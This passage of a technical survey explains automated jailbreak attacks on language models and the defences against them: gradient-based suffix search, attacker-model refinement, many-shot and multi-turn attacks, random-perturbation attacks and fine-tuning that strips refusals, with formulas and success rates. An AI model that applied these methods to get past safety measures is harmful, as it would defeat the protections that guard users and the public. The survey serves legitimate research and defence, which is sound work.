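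Because the attack tests every candidate directly on the model, the gradient only has to produce a reasonable shortlist. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a prediction from the model's hidden states. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) instead changes the search, adding random sampling because always taking the best-looking swap can lead to a poor suffix. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) tries placing the tokens before the request as well as after it.

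GCG finds a universal suffix, one that works for many requests, by adding up the gradients and losses over several requests. Zou and colleagues used 25, starting with one and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than using all 25 from the start. GCG can also add up gradients and losses over several models. Zou and colleagues used Vicuna 7B and 13B, open-weight chatbots trained on ChatGPT's replies. Their gradients can be added because the two models share a tokeniser, so each entry in their lists of gradients refers to the same token.

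### Results on open-weight models

Zou and colleagues built a test set called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. An attack succeeded if the model output the exact text of a string or made any reasonable attempt to comply with a request. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 strings or requests.

| Model | Method | Exact string | Separate suffix for each request | One universal suffix, new requests |
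|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak that AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG on requests. GCG's advantage is much clearer on Llama 2. Oddly, a universal suffix did better on Llama 2 than suffixes made for individual requests. A search on a single request may overfit, making the target opening more likely without leading to a real answer. But the universal result comes from one suffix, so it may also partly reflect luck.

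### Transfer to commercial models

Zou and colleagues then tested their suffixes on models whose weights they could not see, using 388 new requests. They had optimised some suffixes on the two Vicuna models and others on those two plus two Guanaco models.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
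| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row is quoted most often, but it gives the attacker several attempts, using three suffixes and a longer one made by joining them. For PaLM 2, a Google model, Zou and colleagues also checked eight replies to each prompt. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different top figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 87.9% and 53.6%. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

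The attack strings transferred better to some models than to others. They almost never worked on Claude 2, perhaps partly because its chat interface appeared to screen messages before they reached the model. GPT-3.5 was the easiest target, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this was because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. In image classification, attacks often transfer well from a model trained on another model's outputs. More optimisation did not always improve transfer. In one run, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the open-weight models was still falling slowly.

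Despite these limits, the result changed how researchers thought about safety training. Zou and colleagues noted that most of this training targets tricks that people write by hand. Developers can collect these tricks and train against them, but GCG can keep generating new strings using models that anyone can download. Researchers had also spent a decade trying to defend image classifiers against similar attacks, with little success. The newer models in the table were harder to attack, but Zou and colleagues warned against reading this as progress, since those models may just have less in common with Vicuna.

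At first, researchers could say little about why the strings worked. One suffix contained a garbled but recognisable instruction to repeat the first sentence with "Sure" in front, while others had no clear meaning. Researchers only later examined how suffixes affect a model's activations.

### Perplexity filters

To a human reader, most GCG suffixes look like gibberish. They look unusual to a language model too, which suggests a simple defence. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens,

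$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}\big)$$

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter that blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than all the plain AdvBench requests. Across five open-weight models, the filter caught all or nearly all GCG prompts. It also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked ten-token windows separately. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to refuse and suggested sending flagged prompts to a second check.

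An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ppl}}$$

With α = 0.1, nearly all the suffixes got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% got past the window filter. Larger values of α made the attack no better than a plain request. Attacks on images can usually satisfy two such goals at once, but GCG, which has to swap whole tokens, struggled to find strings that were both natural and effective. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed a ten-token window from 17% to 32%.

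These results show that GCG had trouble getting past the filter, but they are weak evidence about other attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings and poorly against one that produced readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also trigger false alarms. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes optimised suffixes whose perplexity overlaps with that of normal instructions, so filters tuned to catch GCG miss them.

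### Random changes to the prompt

GCG suffixes are also fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could push its ASR below 1%. An ordinary request usually survives a few typos, and SmoothLLM exploits this difference. It makes *N* copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and runs the model *M* on all of them. If $Q_j$ is the *j*th altered copy and JB is a judge that returns 1 for a jailbroken reply, the defence computes

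$$V = \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{JB}\big(M(Q_j)\big) > \gamma\right]$$

with γ usually set to ½, and returns a reply that agrees with this majority vote.

The majority vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. If each of ten copies independently has a 20% chance of jailbreaking the model, the chance that more than half succeed is 0.6%. If each has a 60% chance, that chance rises to 63%. SmoothLLM should therefore work best against attacks that depend on exact spelling. In the experiments, two copies with random character swaps cut GCG's success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models. SmoothLLM was less effective against readable jailbreaks written by another language model, reducing their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 by only about half.

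The defence typically needs at most 20 runs of the model, while GCG needs about 256,000 to find a suffix. But random typos also make ordinary answers worse. With 5% of characters changed in each of 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues could avoid much of this loss by using the altered copies only to detect attacks and answering the original prompt when no attack was detected. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) still judged the trade-off unfavourable and proposed changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

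Robey and colleagues also tried to break their own defence, SmoothLLM. GCG cannot follow a gradient through the defence's random character changes, so they attacked a differentiable approximation of SmoothLLM and tested the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM itself. These worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. The result is encouraging, but an attacker with a better approximation might find stronger suffixes.

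### AutoDAN and readable attacks

Both defences made unreadable strings less useful, and in October 2023 two groups published methods for optimising readable strings. Each group named its method AutoDAN, after the hand-written DAN prompts.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, built the prompt from left to right, one token at a time. This makes fluent text easier to find than GCG does, because changing a word early in a finished sentence can spoil everything after it. For each new token, the method shortlists candidates using both the gradient and the probability that the model itself gives to that token. It then runs the model on the shortlist and scores each candidate *x* by

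$$w\,\log p\big(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt}, x\big) + \log p\big(x \mid \text{prompt}\big)$$

where *w* sets the weight given to the attack. The method samples the next token according to these scores. The balance adjusts itself to the sentence. After the word "by", many continuations read naturally and the attack can choose among them. After "by inject", almost the only natural continuation is "ing", so the second term decides.

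Zhu and colleagues set a perplexity filter at 884, a level that flagged 10% of ordinary user prompts. On Vicuna 7B, the results on new requests were:

| Method | Suffix perplexity | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The median ordinary prompt had a perplexity of 126, so by this measure AutoDAN's suffixes were more natural than most real users' prompts. A filter strict enough to bring AutoDAN's attack success rate below 60% would have flagged more than 90% of normal prompts. GCG's perplexity was higher than the 32,000 that a model would give if it guessed uniformly from its vocabulary.

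AutoDAN's suffixes also transferred better than GCG's. When made using only Vicuna 7B, they jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 66.1% of requests and GPT-4 on 29.4%, compared with 16.7% and 0.0% for GCG suffixes made the same way. Zou and colleagues had reported 34% for GCG suffixes made using two Vicuna models, so GCG's transfer depended heavily on how the attacker made the suffixes and which version of the target model was attacked.

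Some of the automatically written prompts set the request in a fictional city, asked for the answer in a foreign language or demanded a complicated format. Zhu and colleagues gave the search no examples of jailbreaks, but it found the same kinds of tricks that people had been using, apparently because these were among the readable ways to raise the target's probability. However, their main tests used weakly guarded models, one of which, Pythia 12B, answered 84% of the requests without any attack. They also measured success by checking replies for refusal phrases, which overstated the ASR by 9 to 15 percentage points compared with hand labels for 600 replies.

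The other *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hand-written jailbreak and uses a language model to write varied versions of it. A genetic algorithm then keeps the versions with the lowest GCG loss, swaps sentences between them and replaces words with near-synonyms that scored well in other prompts. The method uses the target model's probabilities but not its gradients. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting prompts also get past perplexity filters.

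### Embedding-space attacks

GCG is slow because it has to produce text. An attacker who runs the model can skip this step and feed it vectors directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) sketched this idea, noting that researchers had mostly ignored it because commercial services accept only text. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested it on open-weight models. They placed extra vectors after the embeddings *e* of an ordinary request and repeatedly updated them by

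$$e_{adv}^{t+1} = e_{adv}^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla\mathcal{L}\big(F(e \,\|\, e_{adv}^{t}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

where *F* is the model, *y* the agreeable opening, α the step size and ∥ means that one sequence follows the other. This is the sign step from the panda attack, repeated many times and with no limit on the total change. It moves all the added vectors at once, and they usually end up at points that do not correspond to any token, so nobody could type the result into a chat window. Embeddings are the starting values of the residual stream, which makes this an attack on the model's activations, although only at the point where they enter the first layer. The goal is still the opening of the reply.

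Without the restriction to real tokens, the search reached the target opening in nine steps on average, which Schwinn and colleagues estimated was about 10,000 times faster than comparable attacks on text. On Llama 2, the first vectors to produce the opening led to a successful reply for 68.5% of requests. The figure was 100% when a request counted as a success if any set of vectors tried during the search worked. Both figures come from checking replies for refusal phrases, but a separate classifier also found significantly more toxic language in replies from three of the four models.

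A universal embedding attack trained on 130 requests succeeded on 93.6% of the others after 90 steps. Fine-tuning the same model to remove its refusals reached 88.8% after 50 steps and needed four times as much memory. These results show that someone with a model's weights can get past its refusals with little compute and without changing the weights. They don't show that embedding attacks are stronger than fine-tuning in general, because Schwinn and colleagues tried only one fine-tuning recipe.

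They also used the attack to look for knowledge that a developer had tried to delete. They wrote 55 questions about Harry Potter and put them to a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the books. The original model answered 19 correctly and the altered one 2. With the best embedding attack, the altered model answered 17 (30.9%) correctly at least once, which showed that the knowledge was still in its weights. Much of this recovery may come from repeated attempts, because sampling 100 ordinary replies per question found the answer to 27.8% of them.

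Jain and colleagues had observed that an attacker with a model's weights could fine-tune away its refusals, so embedding attacks mainly save such an attacker time. They may pose a different risk to people who download models. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) shows that an attacker can also optimise embeddings to act as hidden triggers without changing the model's weights, and advises users to check where their models come from.

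### Soft-GCG

An attacker who wants text could optimise vectors first and then replace each with the nearest token, but this often destroys the effect. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, reduced this problem by moving gradually from vectors to tokens. Their method, Soft-GCG, represents each suffix position as a mixture of every token in the vocabulary. For position *i*, it stores a list of adjustable scores $\phi_i$ and computes the mixture

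$$\tilde{s}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\phi_i + g_i}{\tau}\right), \qquad e(\tilde{s}_i) = \sum_{v \in V} [\tilde{s}_i]_v\, E_v$$

Here $g_i$ is random noise that helps the search avoid poor solutions, $E_v$ is the embedding of token *v*, and τ is a temperature. The model receives the weighted average $e(\tilde{s}_i)$, so the attacker can improve all the scores at once by ordinary gradient descent.

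Lowering the temperature, τ, turns the mixture into a single token. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares without noise are 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the first token's share is more than 99.99%. In one schedule, Cakar and colleagues lowered τ steadily from 2.0 to 0.1, so that little changed when they finally picked the highest-scoring token at each position. An earlier attack had used the same mathematical method, called Gumbel-softmax, but failed on every Llama 2 request in Zou and colleagues' tests.

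On Llama 2 7B Chat, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes and GCG took 81 minutes on the same hardware, a 33-fold speed-up. Soft-GCG also had the higher ASR. But in their long runs, Cakar and colleagues generated only one suffix per configuration and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. They used the same criterion in another part of the paper, where they also optimised suffixes against internal refusal signals. There, GCG had an ASR of 76% after 200 steps, and requests with no suffix had an ASR of 39%, but two automated safety classifiers found no harmful replies in either case. The paper therefore gives good evidence that Soft-GCG is faster at finding suffixes that avoid refusal phrases, but it is less clear how much faster it obtains harmful answers.

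Larger models were harder to attack. On Google's Gemma 3 family, the ASR was 57.7% for the version with 1 billion weights, 33.6% for 4 billion and 0.0% for 12 billion. The smallest version, with 270 million, scored 100%, but its replies had become incoherent. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way that is harder to suppress. They also point to Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, which gives a 20-token suffix over 5 million scores to adjust, compared with 640,000 for Llama 2. But all the Gemma 3 models share that vocabulary, so it cannot by itself explain why the ASR fell as size increased. Better safety training or too short a search could also explain the decline. The Gemma runs lasted only 500 steps, and Cakar and colleagues did not try longer suffixes or longer runs on larger models, for safety reasons and because they lacked the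 computing power.

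## 2023 and 2024: automated attacks that see only the model's replies

Customers of a commercial service don't have the model weights that GCG needs, but they can send a prompt, read the reply and try again. In October 2023 researchers began to automate this process by having one language model write jailbreaks for another. Later attacks relied on very long prompts, gradual conversations or repetition.

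### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, handed the work of the human jailbreak writer to a language model. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model receives the goal and some examples of one approach, which is role play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. It writes a prompt.
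2. The target model replies to the prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. A judge marks the reply as a success or a failure.
4. After a failure, the attacker model sees the prompt, the reply and the score. It comments on how to improve the prompt and writes a new one.

If the target refused to write the landlord limerick for a play, for example, the attacker model might identify the play as a weak excuse and add a plot.

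PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, so it sends the target at most 90 prompts. Most successes came in the first or second round, and each further round added fewer. Running many conversations therefore probably matters more than refining the prompts within each one.

In tests with 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna 13B, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. Successful attacks on these models took between 10 and 33 queries on average, compared with about 256,000 model evaluations for GCG. An attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost about three cents. Ten popular hand-written jailbreaks averaged only 3% on the same version of GPT-4, so automation helped even where the old prompts had mostly stopped working. But PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests against Llama 2 and 3% against Claude 1,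 and it never succeeded against Claude 2.

The judge was Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. In a test on 100 replies, it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human experts identified and wrongly flagged 7% of the other replies. Chao and colleagues chose it because they considered false alarms worse than missed jailbreaks.

The open-weight model Mixtral was the best attacker, though not the largest. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 88% of requests and GPT-3.5 on 69%, perhaps because GPT-3.5's own safety training interfered. PAIR's prompts were readable, so a perplexity filter lowered its ASR on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%, while GCG's fell from 56% to 3%. SmoothLLM worked better against PAIR, lowering its ASR to 39%.

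### TAP

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. Its method is called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt TAP has kept. A second model, the evaluator, discards any that have drifted off the subject, since an attacker model trying to obtain a rude limerick might end up asking for a polite letter, which the target would readily write. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores its replies from 1 to 10. The search ends if a reply scores 10. Otherwise TAP keeps the ten best prompts and starts another round, up to a maximum of ten rounds.

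Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 AdvBench requests, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the ASR and the average number of queries to the target. The target models were current in 2023 and early 2024.

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94%, 14.7 queries | 98%, 11.8 queries |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0%, 60.0 queries | 4%, 66.4 queries |
| GPT-4 | 60%, 39.6 queries | 90%, 28.8 queries |
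| GPT-4 Turbo | 44%, 47.1 queries | 84%, 22.5 queries |
| GPT-4o | 78%, 40.3 queries | 94%, 16.2 queries |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24%, 55.0 queries | 60%, 116.2 queries |

To find out which parts of TAP helped, the researchers removed one at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again. Removing branching lowered the attack success rate from 84% to 48%, even though they ran the weaker attack 40 times for each request. Removing only the check for off-topic prompts lowered the rate to 72% and more than doubled the number of queries. Off-topic prompts wasted queries and could also displace better prompts from the ten kept in each round.

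TAP also worked when Llama Guard screened the target's replies. Its success rate was 84% on GPT-4 and 96% on GPT-4o, although it needed 50 queries on GPT-4o. An attacker model that works only from replies can revise its prompt after a refusal, whether the refusal came from the target or from a filter.

Success rates from the TAP and PAIR papers are not comparable. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 is 60% in the TAP paper but 48% in the PAIR paper, which used different requests, a different judge and a different version of GPT-4. The gap is much larger for GCG on Llama 2, with a success rate of 54% in the TAP paper and 2% in the PAIR paper's main results.

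### Many-shot jailbreaking

During 2023, the longest context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers could use this space by filling the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adding the question they wanted answered. With enough of these examples, or "shots", the model continued the pattern and answered the final question too.

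Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. A model that sees ten English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate the eleventh. In the attack, the prompt contains examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model learns from them to comply too.

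Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-probability (NLL) of a harmful reply, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce it. It fell as a power law in the number of shots *n*:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants fitted to each model and task. Take invented values of *C* = 40 and *k* = 0.5. With 16 shots, the NLL is 10 and the reply has a probability of 0.005%. With 256 shots, the NLL is 2.5 and the probability is 8%. An attack can therefore seem useless at 16 shots and dangerous at 256 although the underlying trend is smooth.

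The power-law trend held up to hundreds of shots on models including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found it again on Llama 3.1 8B. Harmless tasks such as trivia and common-sense questions followed similar curves. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, interprets this as a sign that the power law is a general property of in-context learning. The attack also tended to work better on larger models. If larger models learn more readily from examples, this ability would make them both more useful and easier to jailbreak.

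This makes the attack hard to remove by training. According to Schaeffer, one of the researchers, fine-tuning against it increased the number of shots an attacker needed but left the scaling law unchanged. In the invented example, doubling *C* would raise the number of shots needed for the same probability from 256 to 1,024, which is an obstacle only if the context window is too short to hold them. Altering the prompt before it reached the model worked better and in one case cut the ASR from 61% to 2%.

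### Crescendo

Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe an attack called Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attack spreads the request over a conversation, so no single message has to contain all of it. The attacker starts with a harmless general question and asks for slightly more at each turn, referring back to what the model has just written. For the limerick, a user might first ask about the history of satirical verse, then for a gentle example about landlords, then for one with more bite. The model's earlier cooperative replies also probably make another one more likely, as invented dialogues do in many-shot jailbreaking.

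Russinovich and colleagues reported high success rates on ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude models, and built a tool that runs the conversation automatically. The attack also got past circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it begins to produce harmful text. Earlier tests had found that circuit breakers reduced the ASR of various single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) ran automated Crescendo attacks of up to ten turns on a model with this defence, and an automated scorer counted 54.2% as successful. That figure is approximate because the scorer sometimes disagreed with the researchers' own definition of success, so they also carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

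### Best-of-N

The simplest of these attacks needs no attacker model or plan. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the capitalisation of a harmful request, scrambled letters within words and altered some characters, then sent the result to the model. They repeated this with new random changes until a judge flagged a reply as harmful or they had made *N* attempts. They reviewed the flagged replies by hand.

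With 10,000 attempts for each of 159 requests, the attack success rate was 89% on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Unaltered requests, sent once each, succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini. With 100 attempts per request, the rate was 41% on Claude and 50% on GPT-4o, where the attempts cost $9 in total. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests to the circuit-breaker model. The same method worked with images of text in varied fonts and with recordings at varied speeds and pitches.

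These changes are much like SmoothLLM's random typos, but SmoothLLM's majority vote returns the usual outcome, while a Best-of-N attacker keeps the rare exception.

Hughes and colleagues also compared the attack with repeating the plain request. With 500 attempts, the altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as the plain ones, depending on the model. But when sent again, the successful prompts produced harmful replies only about 30% of the time on average. The researchers also found no pattern that separated the successful changes from the others, which suggests that variety matters more than any particular change.

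### How success grows with more attempts

If each attempt on every request succeeded independently with probability *p* = 0.1%, the expected ASR would be 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues instead found that their results roughly followed

$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}(N) = a\,N^{-b}$$

The table compares this power law with independent attempts. The last column follows a curve drawn through the two published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, which imply that *b* is about 0.28. The other values in the column are calculated from that curve.

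| Attempts | Independent attempts, *p* = 0.1% | Power law through the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 41% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 63% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 78% (measured) |
| 100,000 | 100% | 88% |

The curves nearly meet at 1,000 attempts, but the power law rises earlier and then much more slowly. An attacker therefore gets many successes in relatively few attempts but needs far more attempts to get the last few.

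A mixture of easy and hard requests produces the same kind of curve even when every attempt is independent, so the curve doesn't show that attempts influence one another. Suppose half the requests have a 1% chance of success per attempt and half have a 0.01% chance. The overall ASR is then 32% after 100 attempts, 55% after 1,000 and 82% after 10,000. The requests in the experiment did vary in difficulty, and those that were hard on one model tended to be hard on others.

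Hughes and colleagues used the power law to predict the attack success rate after 10,000 text attempts from the results of the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with a high success rate.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. In his model, request *b* has a barrier $E_b$, and an attempt on it succeeds with probability of about $e^{-E_b}$. The share of requests that survive *N* attempts is then

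$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx \big\langle e^{-N e^{-E_b}} \big\rangle_b$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over requests. If the barriers follow a bell curve, extremely hard requests are too rare to sustain a power law, and the survival rate falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale. That would explain why the earlier forecasts were too low for the weaker models. With parameters fitted to at most 100 altered prompts per request, the model predicted results for 10,000. But Biroli tested only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and mostly added noise to the embeddings instead of changing characters, so his results may not carry over to large commercial models.

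Attackers can also combine methods. When Hughes and colleagues tested a prompt with 100 many-shot examples on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on only 6.3% of requests by itself. Adding such examples to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed for a 74% attack success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

### Thirteen attacks compared

By 2026 there were dozens of attacks, but most had been tested on different models with different judges. Xu and colleagues ran 13 of them on the same ten models, released between 2023 and 2025, using requests from HarmBench, which was also the source of the Best-of-N requests. They sorted the attacks into seven families by their main mechanism. The table shows nine of the attacks, with at least one from each family. "Transferred ASR" is the success rate when prompts made for one model are used on another, and "tokens" is the average number of tokens used per attack on Llama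 3 8B.

| Attack | Family | Average ASR | Transferred ASR | Tokens | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Human-designed strategy (disguises the request as another task) | 66.6% | 32.3% | 5,682 | 0.44 |
| ActorBreaker | Multi-turn conversation | 61.4% | 30.6% | 81,789 | 0.15 |
| LLM-Adaptive | Search guided by token probabilities | 57.7% | 43.4% | 444,005 | 0.03 |
| CodeAttacker | Human-designed strategy (puts the request into code) | 54.6% | 18.0% | 889 | 0.06 |
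| GPTFuzzer | Mutated templates | 52.2% | 7.8% | 15,959 | 0.24 |
| PAIR | Attacker model | 50.2% | 28.4% | 74,162 | 0.31 |
| Flip | Rearranged text | 41.5% | 22.9% | 2,406 | 0.11 |
| Multijail | Model-specific weakness (less common languages) | 29.7% | 19.2% | 1,827 | 0.18 |
| Best-of-N | Rearranged text | 18.1% | 4.1% | 28,781 | 0.16 |

The best attack depends on what the attacker needs. ReNeLLM has the highest average attack success rate (ASR) but is the least consistent. LLM-Adaptive is the most consistent and transfers best, but it uses 500 times as many tokens as CodeAttacker, whose average ASR is within about three percentage points of LLM-Adaptive's. GPTFuzzer beats PAIR on the original models, but PAIR's prompts transfer more than three times as often.

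An attack's family says little about its strength. The four attacks in the human-designed strategy family range from 25.6% to 66.6%. Averages also hide large differences between models. LLM-Adaptive scored at least 91% on six of the ten models and 5% or less on the other four. Xu and colleagues capture this with a concentration index. If $\alpha_i$ is an attack's success rate on model *i*, the index is

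$$\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\right)^2$$

For ten models, the score is 0.10 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16, about the same as an attack that works equally well on six models and fails on four. CodeAttacker and ActorBreaker both scored 0.11, so their success was spread much more evenly across the models.

The published instability scores match the spread of about ten success-or-failure results for the same question, averaged over twelve questions. An attack that succeeds once in ten tries therefore gets the same score as one that succeeds nine times, and an attack that always fails looks perfectly stable. Best-of-N's score of 0.16 may partly reflect consistent failure.

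Another reason Best-of-N jailbreaking ranked last is that it depends on making many attempts, and an average of 28,781 tokens per request allows far fewer than the 10,000 that Hughes and colleagues used. The 13 attacks compared did not include TAP, Crescendo or many-shot jailbreaking.

Xu and colleagues conclude that newer models are much more robust, which is true of some models they tested but not all. The average ASR was 59.2% on GPT-3.5, 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini, but 61.8% on Qwen3-235B, one of the newest models in the test. Even on the two models with low averages, the ReNeLLM attack usually succeeded, with an ASR of 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% on o1-mini.

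They also tested five defences on two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and measured the share of otherwise successful attempts that each defence blocked. A filter that reads the model's hidden states blocked at least 96% of them for 11 of the 13 attacks. Llama Guard blocked nearly all of those from LLM-Adaptive, but only 25% of PAIR's on Mistral and none on Llama. A reminder in the system prompt added 87 tokens and worked far better on Llama than on Mistral. Circuit breakers added almost no runtime overhead and gave fairly broad protection. Rewriting the model's replies took about 30 seconds and often achieved little.

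ActorBreaker, the only multi-turn attack in the test, was the hardest to stop overall. No defence prevented more than 65% of its successes on either model, and the hidden-state filter prevented only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama. Xu and colleagues suggest that safety training contains mostly short, single-turn exchanges, so it barely covers long conversations.

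## From late 2023: attacks that change the weights

By late 2023, OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as prompt it. Customers uploaded example conversations, and OpenAI trained a private copy of the model on them.

### Fine-tuning away refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested what such training does to a model's refusals. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2 7B Chat on their own hardware. In both cases, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the example answers more probable:

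$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the system prompt in example *i*, $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the answer. No term in the formula preserves what the model learned earlier, including its refusals.

The harmful datasets contained 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. An "identity-shifting" dataset contained 10 harmless conversations in which the model played a completely obedient assistant and began its answers by promising to comply. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful. After training, Qi and colleagues sent each model 330 new harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst rating. The starting rates differ because each dataset came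 with its own system prompt.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama 2 on ten took five gradient steps. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had not just memorised a few answers.

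A company can screen the data that customers upload, but OpenAI's checks at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 flagged all of them when Qi and colleagues gave it a rubric, so a better filter was possible. No filter they tried caught the identity-shifting examples, which contained nothing harmful. The attacker has to keep using the obedient-assistant system prompt after fine-tuning, but that prompt alone did not stop the original models from refusing.

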